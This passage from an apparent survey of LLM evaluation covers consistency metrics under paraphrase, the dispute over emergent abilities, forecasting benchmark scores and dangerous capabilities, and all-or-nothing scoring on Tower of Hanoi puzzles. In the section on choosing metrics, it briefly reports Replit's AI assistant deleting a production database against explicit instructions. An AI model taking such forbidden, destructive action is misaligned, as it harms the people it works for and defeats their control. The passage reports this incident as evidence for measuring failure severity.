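The variable model scores 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 on Access@5 and 0.6⁵ = 0.08 on Reliable@5. At k = 2, the two metrics always add up to twice the mean, because 1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a for any a. For a given mean, a gain in one is therefore an equal loss in the other. The consistent model scores 0.60 on both, and the variable model scores 0.84 on Access@2 and 0.36 on Reliable@2. Both pairs add up to 1.2.

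Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks: SimpleQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics problems), and BFCL (requests that require calling a software tool correctly). GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, varying sentence structure or tone. The researchers discarded those that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the remaining paraphrases had the same meaning as the originals, and a third program checked that each version logically implied the other. Five people then reviewed 1,072 of the accepted pairs from three of the benchmarks and agreed with 97% to 98% of the decisions.

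The researchers kept only questions with at least five valid formulations. This left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten formulations each. The models answered at a temperature of zero. The table gives the median across models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Correct under every wording | Correct under at least one | Result depends on wording |
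|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

SimpleQA has a low figure in the last column because the models got most of its questions wrong however they were worded.

Because one different result is enough for a question to count in the last column, the share there tends to grow with the number of wordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of success under each of nine wordings would fail at least once on 37% of questions, so a share that high is compatible with a model that is usually right. Some of the variation isn't due to wording. When the researchers ran four models again on identical GSM8K prompts, between 1% and 2% of the results changed, which altered the estimated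 accessibility of 6% to 12% of questions.

Another of their figures doesn't have the first problem. For the median model, the original wording gave the opposite result from most wordings on 15% of TruthfulQA questions and 11% of MMLU questions. These reversals went in both directions, so they largely cancel out in the average. They matter more to a developer who reads the failed questions to find out what a model can't do.

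### Models with nearly equal averages

Excluding SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of these pairs, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite order.

These reversals are partly a result of the arithmetic. If two models have exactly the same mean, the one ahead on Reliable@2 must be behind on Access@2, so selecting pairs with nearly equal means makes reversals likely. Many of the reversals are also tiny. The models differed by more than 2 points on both metrics in only 11 pairs, and both differences were statistically significant in 8 of those.

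The larger reversals could still affect a choice between models. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical means, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4 mini led the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 but trailed it by 6.8 on Access@5. On questions each model could answer under at least one wording, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.50 attempts per success and Qwen3 averaged 1.92.

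A change to a single model can have the same effect. Turning on reasoning mode in six Qwen3 models raised their average Access@5 on MMLU from 84.4% to 87.2% but lowered their average Reliable@5 from 54.7% to 44.9%. On GSM8K, it raised both scores.

Across all models, including those far apart in ability, ranking by accuracy gave a similar order to ranking by the share of questions answered correctly under every wording (Kendall's tau between 0.83 and 0.93). This fits the earlier evidence that rewording mostly reorders models of similar ability.

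Testing two wordings of half the questions provides these measurements with the same number of answers as an ordinary benchmark run, which tests one wording of every question. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this approach nearly always estimated the mean, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a very inconsistent model, but often not to tell apart two models that are nearly tied.

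### Rewording compared with asking again

A model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, so when its answer changes after a rewording, the new wording may not be the cause. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes studies that take one sample per prompt, because they can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

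Faghih and colleagues tested this with four models and about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each model answered seven wordings of each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, pairs of answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right.

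Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the TruthfulQA result. The human reviewers rejected about 2% of that benchmark's paraphrases, so at most about 4% of pairs of wordings would include a faulty one, but the gap is more than 10 points.

They also compared five attempts using different wordings with five attempts using the same wording. Varying the wording raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeating a single prompt therefore tends to understate what a persistent user could get from a model by rephrasing, and to overstate how dependable the model is for people who word the same request differently. *JudgeSense* (2026) similarly found that rewording an LLM judge's prompt lowers agreement more than rerunning the same prompt does, on all four judging tasks it tested.

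### Machine-made paraphrases and small models

The paraphrases are not a sample of what users write. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 13 models, called such paraphrases a "conservative lower bound" on the variety of real language. This is plausible for the range of wordings, because real requests also contain mistakes and leave out facts. But models aren't necessarily less reliable for most users than in the test, because A(q) gives rare wordings the same weight as common ones.

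Reliable@k is also sensitive to errors in the paraphrases. The reviewers rejected 2.3% of the GSM8K paraphrases. If such errors are spread evenly, about 11% of sets of five contain at least one, so even a perfect model could lose up to 11 points. Comparisons between models are less affected, since all models received the same wordings.

Many of the models were small. The largest open model had 32 billion parameters, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, were much weaker than the best available when the study appeared. Most of the results come from models answering without a reasoning mode.

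Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They added nine related prompts to each original and counted a case as solved only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18%, compared with 55% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only three of the nine added prompts were plain rephrasings. The others added an instruction or changed the requirement. On the original and the three rephrasings alone, GPT-5 scored 90.4%. Stronger models thus seem less sensitive to wording, though it still affects them.

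### Which measure suits which use

Pass@k and Access@k suit work in which every attempt gets a reliable check and failures do little harm. In a search for a formal mathematical proof, for example, a proof-checking program rejects every invalid attempt, so 999 failures and one success still produce a proof, and the search uses mainly computing time. Brooker accepts the metric for cases like this, where tasks are simple, checks are reliable and no person has to sit through the failures.

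If a checker accepts some wrong answers, making more attempts doesn't lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose one attempt in twenty is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Pass@k can also show when retrying won't help. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the best model on this measure fully solved only 21.5% of accounting tasks at least once in eight attempts. But Anthropic advises engineers that if a strong model never solves a task in many attempts, the task is often broken.

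Pass^k and Reliable@k suit unattended customer transactions, such as a refund that an agent issues without review. But they don't predict the total number of failures. If 1,000 customers each make a different request once, the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate, so the consistent and variable models in the example above would each fail about 400 requests. The consistent model's advantage is that its failures are predictable, so the company could use testing to find the requests it can't handle and send those to staff.

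For the same reason, neither metric gives the chance of finishing a job with several different steps, although Brooker recommends pass^k for such work. If a job has five different tasks drawn at random, both models have an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of getting all five right, even though the consistent model's Reliable@5 is 60%.

Some failures are also much worse than others. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it. They report the severity of failures separately from their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

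## GPT-3 arithmetic and the dispute over emergent abilities

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, so the chances of getting each digit right multiply, as the chances of passing each trial do in pass^k. A model that gets more than half of the digits in its five-digit answers right can therefore still score close to zero. Much of the dispute over emergent abilities, the skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, is about this effect.

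*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples from earlier research. In these examples, scores stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes, then climb well above it. One of the best-known cases is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models described in 2020. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Addition and subtraction with four or five digits required 175 billion parameters.

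The claim has two parts, which critics later named sharpness and unpredictability. Wei and colleagues derived the second from the first, reasoning that if every small model scores at chance, their scores can't be used to predict the later rise. One of their examples is a test of word meanings called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

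### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had improved gradually and that the metrics had made the improvement look sudden. Their argument starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each token of a text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many experiments have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law:

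loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Reversing the logarithm gives the chance of getting a single token right, which rises just as smoothly:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Suppose the answer has L tokens and the metric is exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

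The expected number of wrong tokens, which is roughly the token edit distance, is

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same improvement.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes, on average, one wrong token from a five-token answer and adds 14 points to exact match. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one wrong token but adds 42 points.

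The effect is easy to see on the graphs usually used in this research, which plot model size on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Exact match on five tokens then goes from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%, which looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Longer answers delay the rise in exact match, because the score reaches 37% only when the loss has fallen to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer.

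Multiple-choice accuracy distorts measured progress in another way, because a tiny change in the probabilities a model assigns to the answers can move a question's score from 0 to 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo therefore call it a discontinuous metric, while they call exact match nonlinear.

### When a low score looks like zero

A curve like p^L never reaches zero, but a test with n questions can't record any score between 0 and 1/n. A small model that gets each token right a quarter of the time would have an exact-match rate of 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, on five-digit answers. That is about a hundred times better than picking five digits at random, yet the model would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

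The choice of model sizes can also hide a gradual rise. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase, and a steady rise across that gap looks like a jump when only its two ends are plotted.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked these four models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models were above chance even by exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

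The extra questions are better evidence than the switch to edit distance. A model can lower its edit distance by learning that the product of two two-digit numbers has three or four digits, without learning to multiply. An above-chance rate of fully correct answers is harder to get that way, although some of the correct answers may be to problems that were easy or memorised. Four model sizes are also few for judging whether a curve is smooth or jumps.

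The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. To look for jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score from the BIG-Bench paper:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. Results of 1, 2, 3 and 60 from increasingly large models give a score of 59, while results of 0, 20, 40 and 60 give 3. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. One of the original claim's proponents had separately labelled cases of emergence by hand, and multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them.

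That percentage should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two metrics. If they produced most of the results, they would also account for most of the jumps, even if they didn't cause them. A more direct check rescored the public outputs of LaMDA, a Google model family. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

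Some jumps would probably also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for one.

For the third test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. In a type of network that compresses and then reconstructs images, the average error fell smoothly as the network grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. In a network that classified handwritten characters, gradual progress turned into a jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the model, but they can't establish that this happened in each of the language tasks.

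### What the explanation leaves open

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, writing that exact match might hide gradual gains. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were flat. So the two sides largely agree about the data. Wei and colleagues still thought the explanation incomplete, because it doesn't account for why the individual steps of a solution improve when they do, and because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right.

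The discontinuity of multiple-choice accuracy only partly answers the second point. It explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark's average jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, and p^L does not explain why they would.

The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. A model that gets 70% of its digits right gets 17% of five-digit answers fully right if its mistakes are spread at random, but 70% if they all fall in the same 30% of answers. Differences in accuracy between digits have the opposite effect, making the exact-match rate lower than the formula predicts. A model that is 95% accurate on four digits and 20% accurate on a hard fifth one averages 80%, for which the formula gives an exact-match rate of 33%, but its actual rate is 16%. The formula therefore explains the general shape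 of the curve better than it predicts any particular score.

Someone who needs a correct total may not care that a wrong one has only one bad digit. At 70% accuracy per digit the model fails on five sums out of six, and at 95% it succeeds on more than three out of four. The steep part of the curve is useful to this person because it marks where the model starts to be worth using. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows gradual progress. It can count under Wei and colleagues' short definition, since small models fail at the task and large ones manage it, but not under Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter one, which requires a sharp and unpredictable change in the model's outputs. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, rejects both framings and argues that emergence concerns how a network's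 overall behaviour arises from many simple units, which is separate from whether anyone can forecast a score.

### Changes that a smoother metric doesn't remove

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the reported cases of emergent abilities might well be artefacts, not that language models can never have such abilities. Later work has found changes that are harder to attribute to the metric.

One candidate for a threshold that doesn't come from the metric is a task that small models are structurally unable to do. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Its author calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage explanation. It is a good counterexample to the idea that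 all thresholds come from metrics, but it doesn't show whether the tasks in BIG-Bench have thresholds of this kind.

Abrupt changes also occur while a single model is being trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes induction heads, which are components that continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. In the models studied, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same stretch, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text, and the training loss, a continuous quantity, showed a small bump. When researchers altered one-layer models so that induction heads could form, those models gained an ability they otherwise never developed. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, though it comes from tracking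 models during training rather than comparing finished models of different sizes.

The most direct challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that size was the wrong variable, because a small model trained on enough good text can beat a larger one. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. So they trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's scores with its average loss on that text, called the pre-training loss.

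Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the GSM8K math problems in English and in Chinese.

A threshold in loss turns into a threshold in size when the amount of training text is fixed. If the loss follows

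loss(N) = m + (N₀/N)^a

where m is the lowest loss that growth alone can reach, and N₀ and a are positive constants, then the loss drops below a threshold η once

N > N₀ / (η − m)^(1/a)

More or better training can bring a smaller model below the same threshold. This fits Wei and colleagues' observation that a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not.

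Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. This weakens the LaMDA result, because LaMDA's Brier scores could also have improved without its answers getting better.

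Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU scores began to improve later than scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, because MMLU is harder. Small models often fail to connect the letters A to D with the options, but this probably doesn't explain the delay, since RACE scores improved from the start.

Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat up to the threshold and then rose gradually. This supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they appear sharply, because someone who saw only the flat part would have had no reason to expect the rise. The two mathematics benchmarks are also weaker evidence than the two exams, because they were scored by exact match alone. Losses aren't directly comparable between models that use different training text or split it into tokens differently, so another developer can't use the study's loss of 2.2 as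 a warning level.

Similar thresholds have turned up on a smaller scale. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes had nearly the same loss when they became able to resume a sequence seen earlier, except for the smallest model in one of the tests. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a shift in word statistics that didn't appear in the loss curve, but they base this on a single tiny model.

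### Smooth in hindsight, predictable in advance

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the reply to Wei and colleagues by saying that the underlying measures follow a "smooth, predictable power law". However, progress can be smooth without being predictable. Researchers with results from every model size can often find a metric that makes progress look gradual, but forecasters have results only from small models and must choose a metric before knowing which one will produce a smooth curve.

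For arithmetic, the derivation above suggests that one could forecast a larger model's score by measuring p on small models, extending the curve to the larger size and raising the result to the power L. This works only if the curve for that task keeps its shape, and raising to the power L magnifies small errors. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per digit and the larger model reaches 90%, the forecast for five-digit answers will be 77% and the actual score 59%. Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves for their six tasks but couldn't use them to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

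Forecasts of benchmark performance have a poor record. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of the curves fitted to benchmark performance extrapolate reliably. Even if the mirage explanation is right about the shape of past progress, most of the difficulty of predicting future performance can remain.

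### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice results remain hard to forecast even when accuracy is replaced with the Brier score, which is continuous. This suggests that discontinuous metrics are not the main obstacle. Rylan Schaeffer was the lead author of both this paper and the 2023 one.

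They used five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the result at each stage of calculating the score tracked the amount of computation used to train the model. The first stage is the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could have written. On ARC-Challenge, this log-probability had a rank correlation with training computation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions.

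The next stage rescales the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the rescaled probabilities into Brier scores made little further difference, but converting them into accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

The wrong options cause the damage because their probabilities also affect the correct option's share of the total. As a model improves, it tends to give more probability to every plausible option, including wrong ones. Suppose that, between a smaller and a larger model, the correct option's probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, a tempting wrong option's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and the others are negligible. The correct option's share falls from 67% to 40%, and the answer changes from right to wrong, even though a graph of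 the correct option's probability would show an improvement.

Even when the correct option's probability is fixed, the score depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. Suppose the correct option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these differences, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is probable enough to compete with the right answer.

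A good forecast would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues saw some hope of doing this, because the probabilities of right and wrong options generally rise together. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting with proxy metrics

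Patel and colleagues tried to measure progress without scoring the final answer. They gave the model an expert's solution and looked at what it would have predicted next at each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones, so this method can show progress while the benchmark score is still at chance.

They took ten measurements at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. They averaged each measurement in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare words or to points where the model was unsure. This produced 80 proxy metrics, which they selected from or combined for each purpose.

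To test forecasting over a long stretch of training, researchers fitted curves to results from versions of OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, saved during its first 80,000 training steps. They then compared the forecasts with the model's accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 1) for the average of ten benchmarks and for four of them individually.

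| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on general text | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| HellaSwag | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| MMLU | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.000 |

The proxy's average error of 2.4 percentage points is less than half that of either older method. But it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenbookQA it was off by about 7 points, while the simplest method was almost exactly right. A developer wouldn't know before the run which benchmarks the proxy would forecast badly.

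The method also ranked different models well. For 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks, the best combination of proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual results, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general text. Patel and colleagues built each combination from scores on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two. In a third experiment, they compared 25 collections of training text in pairs, using very small models to predict which collection in each pair would produce the better one-billion-parameter model. The best proxy was right for more than 85% of pairs and used about one ten-thousandth of the computation that benchmark scores needed for the same reliability.

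These results are useful for developers, but the evidence is limited. The long-range forecasts all come from one training run of one model, and they cover multiple-choice benchmarks, not the hard reasoning tests. No single proxy was best in every case. Patel and colleagues didn't try the method on tasks where models use tools. They also didn't test whether a curve fitted to small models extends to much larger ones, which was the original question about GPT-3.

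### Warning of dangerous abilities

If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones can too. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility and mentioned unintended deception and harmful content among the risks that might appear only in later models.

A score of zero on a pass/fail test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In a test of 50 independent attempts, a model that can do a dangerous task 5% of the time will fail every attempt about once in 13 tests. More attempts, easier versions of the task and credit for partial progress can reveal an ability earlier. A misleading zero is most likely in small tests, and tests of dangerous skills are often small because experts have to write and grade them.

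If an attack works only when every step is right, the danger can rise as sharply as an exact-match score, even when the model improves gradually on each step. But a person with some expertise could correct a model's last few mistakes and benefit from its help long before the model passes the whole test alone. An evaluator therefore needs one metric for the completed task and another for the steps.

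Methods for forecasting such abilities exist, but their range is limited. Barez and colleagues describe one that Snell and colleagues published in 2024. Additional training on a task brings out the ability in models otherwise too weak to show it. By measuring how this effect changes with the amount of additional training, the researchers could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The first GPT-3 model to manage four- or five-digit addition used about 13 times as much computation as the first to manage three-digit addition, according to Wei and colleagues' figures, so a forecast with that range made from the earlier model would not have reached the later one.

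Another method forecasts rare behaviour in an existing model. A test with a few thousand requests may never trigger a harmful answer that millions of users eventually will. Jones and colleagues found in 2025 that the highest probabilities of a harmful answer grow predictably with the number of requests, so they could extrapolate the risk from a small sample to about a thousand times as many requests. The behaviours they studied included helping with dangerous chemistry. This method helps a company decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

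Changes inside a model might give earlier notice of new abilities, since some internal mechanisms form before the behaviour they support. Barez and colleagues caution that in nearly all the evidence for this, researchers identified the mechanism after training and then traced it back through saved versions of the model. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point usually develop abilities at similar stages, but some differ substantially, so a forecast based on one run can be wrong about the next.

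The clearest attempt at a forecast is a 2023 study of memorisation, in which Stella Biderman and others used smaller and partly trained models to predict which passages a full-size model would be able to repeat word for word. They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid missing passages the model will memorise, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means paying to train a large model that leaks the text. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, where the harm from a miss could far exceed the cost of the training run.

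## Long tasks scored all or nothing

All-or-nothing scoring is much harsher on a task with hundreds of steps than on a five-digit sum, because a model that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail the long task almost every time. This effect is central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the larger puzzles, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

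### The Tower of Hanoi test

The best-known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with n disks stacked by size on the first of three pegs. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the smaller ones to another peg, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one, so a puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

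The models had to write every move as a disk number and two peg numbers. A program then replayed the moves to check that each was legal and that the stack ended up on the third peg. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

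Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts and the nine-disk puzzle in none.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then

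P(solved) = p^(2^n − 1)

The table shows this chance for two values of p. The lower one, 99.33%, is the value that gives DeepSeek-R1's result on eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 63 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 127 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.001 |

In the last column, accuracy drops from 81% to 3% as four disks are added, although the model is equally good at every move. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 25 attempts about 44% of the time. So DeepSeek-R1's fall from 18.2% to zero could happen without any change in how well it handles a single move.

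### Objections to the puzzles and the replies

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the results reflect the limits of the test more than limits of reasoning. One objection is that the models ran out of room to write. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list of moves for 12 disks needs about 41,000. The prompt also required complete lists in the models' working, so writing the solution twice would have exceeded the limit. This objection is plausible for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But it can't explain failures at seven or eight disks, because even two lists for eight disks need only about 5,000 tokens.

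In the revision they also point out that, with ten disks, models typically made their first mistake within the first 100 moves, about a tenth of the way through. This is good evidence that lack of space didn't cause the failures, but a small constant error rate would also produce early mistakes. At 99.33% accuracy per move, half of all attempts contain a mistake by move 103, however long the full solution is.

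Another objection concerns River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the grader gave models zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these items but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings.

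The *Comment* also recommends accepting solutions in other forms, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out. For the Tower of Hanoi, a program of a few lines can print every move for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. A program is a good answer for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but a test of following many steps without tools needs the full list of moves.

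Critics had also blamed random sampling, since each extra token is another chance to draw a bad one. So Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, and its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but the result doesn't rule out small errors adding up. A model that always picks its most probable token can still make mistakes, and one is enough to fail. Repeated attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so accuracy at each size will usually be close to 0 or 1, and any failure will look like a collapse.

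All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains much of the steep fall on the Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't explain the results on River Crossing, where models made an illegal move after about four crossings. A model with even an 80% chance of getting each crossing right would solve the three-pair puzzle 9% of the time. The scoring also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. If its error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both puzzles.

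The scoring also does not affect how much the models wrote while reasoning. That amount rose with puzzle size and then fell near the point of collapse, even though most models had plenty of tokens left. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their output limits. This might explain why they cut their work short on the longest puzzles, but it is a less convincing explanation for eight disks.

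Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models did no better when the prompt included the solution method. They took this as a sign that the models can't reliably follow logical steps. Another possible explanation is that the models could already produce the method without being given it, and failed because they made a mistake while carrying out a long plan.

### How small errors limit the length of a task

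Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, favour this second reading. They measure a model by its horizon length, the number of steps it can complete with a given chance of success, s. If every step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

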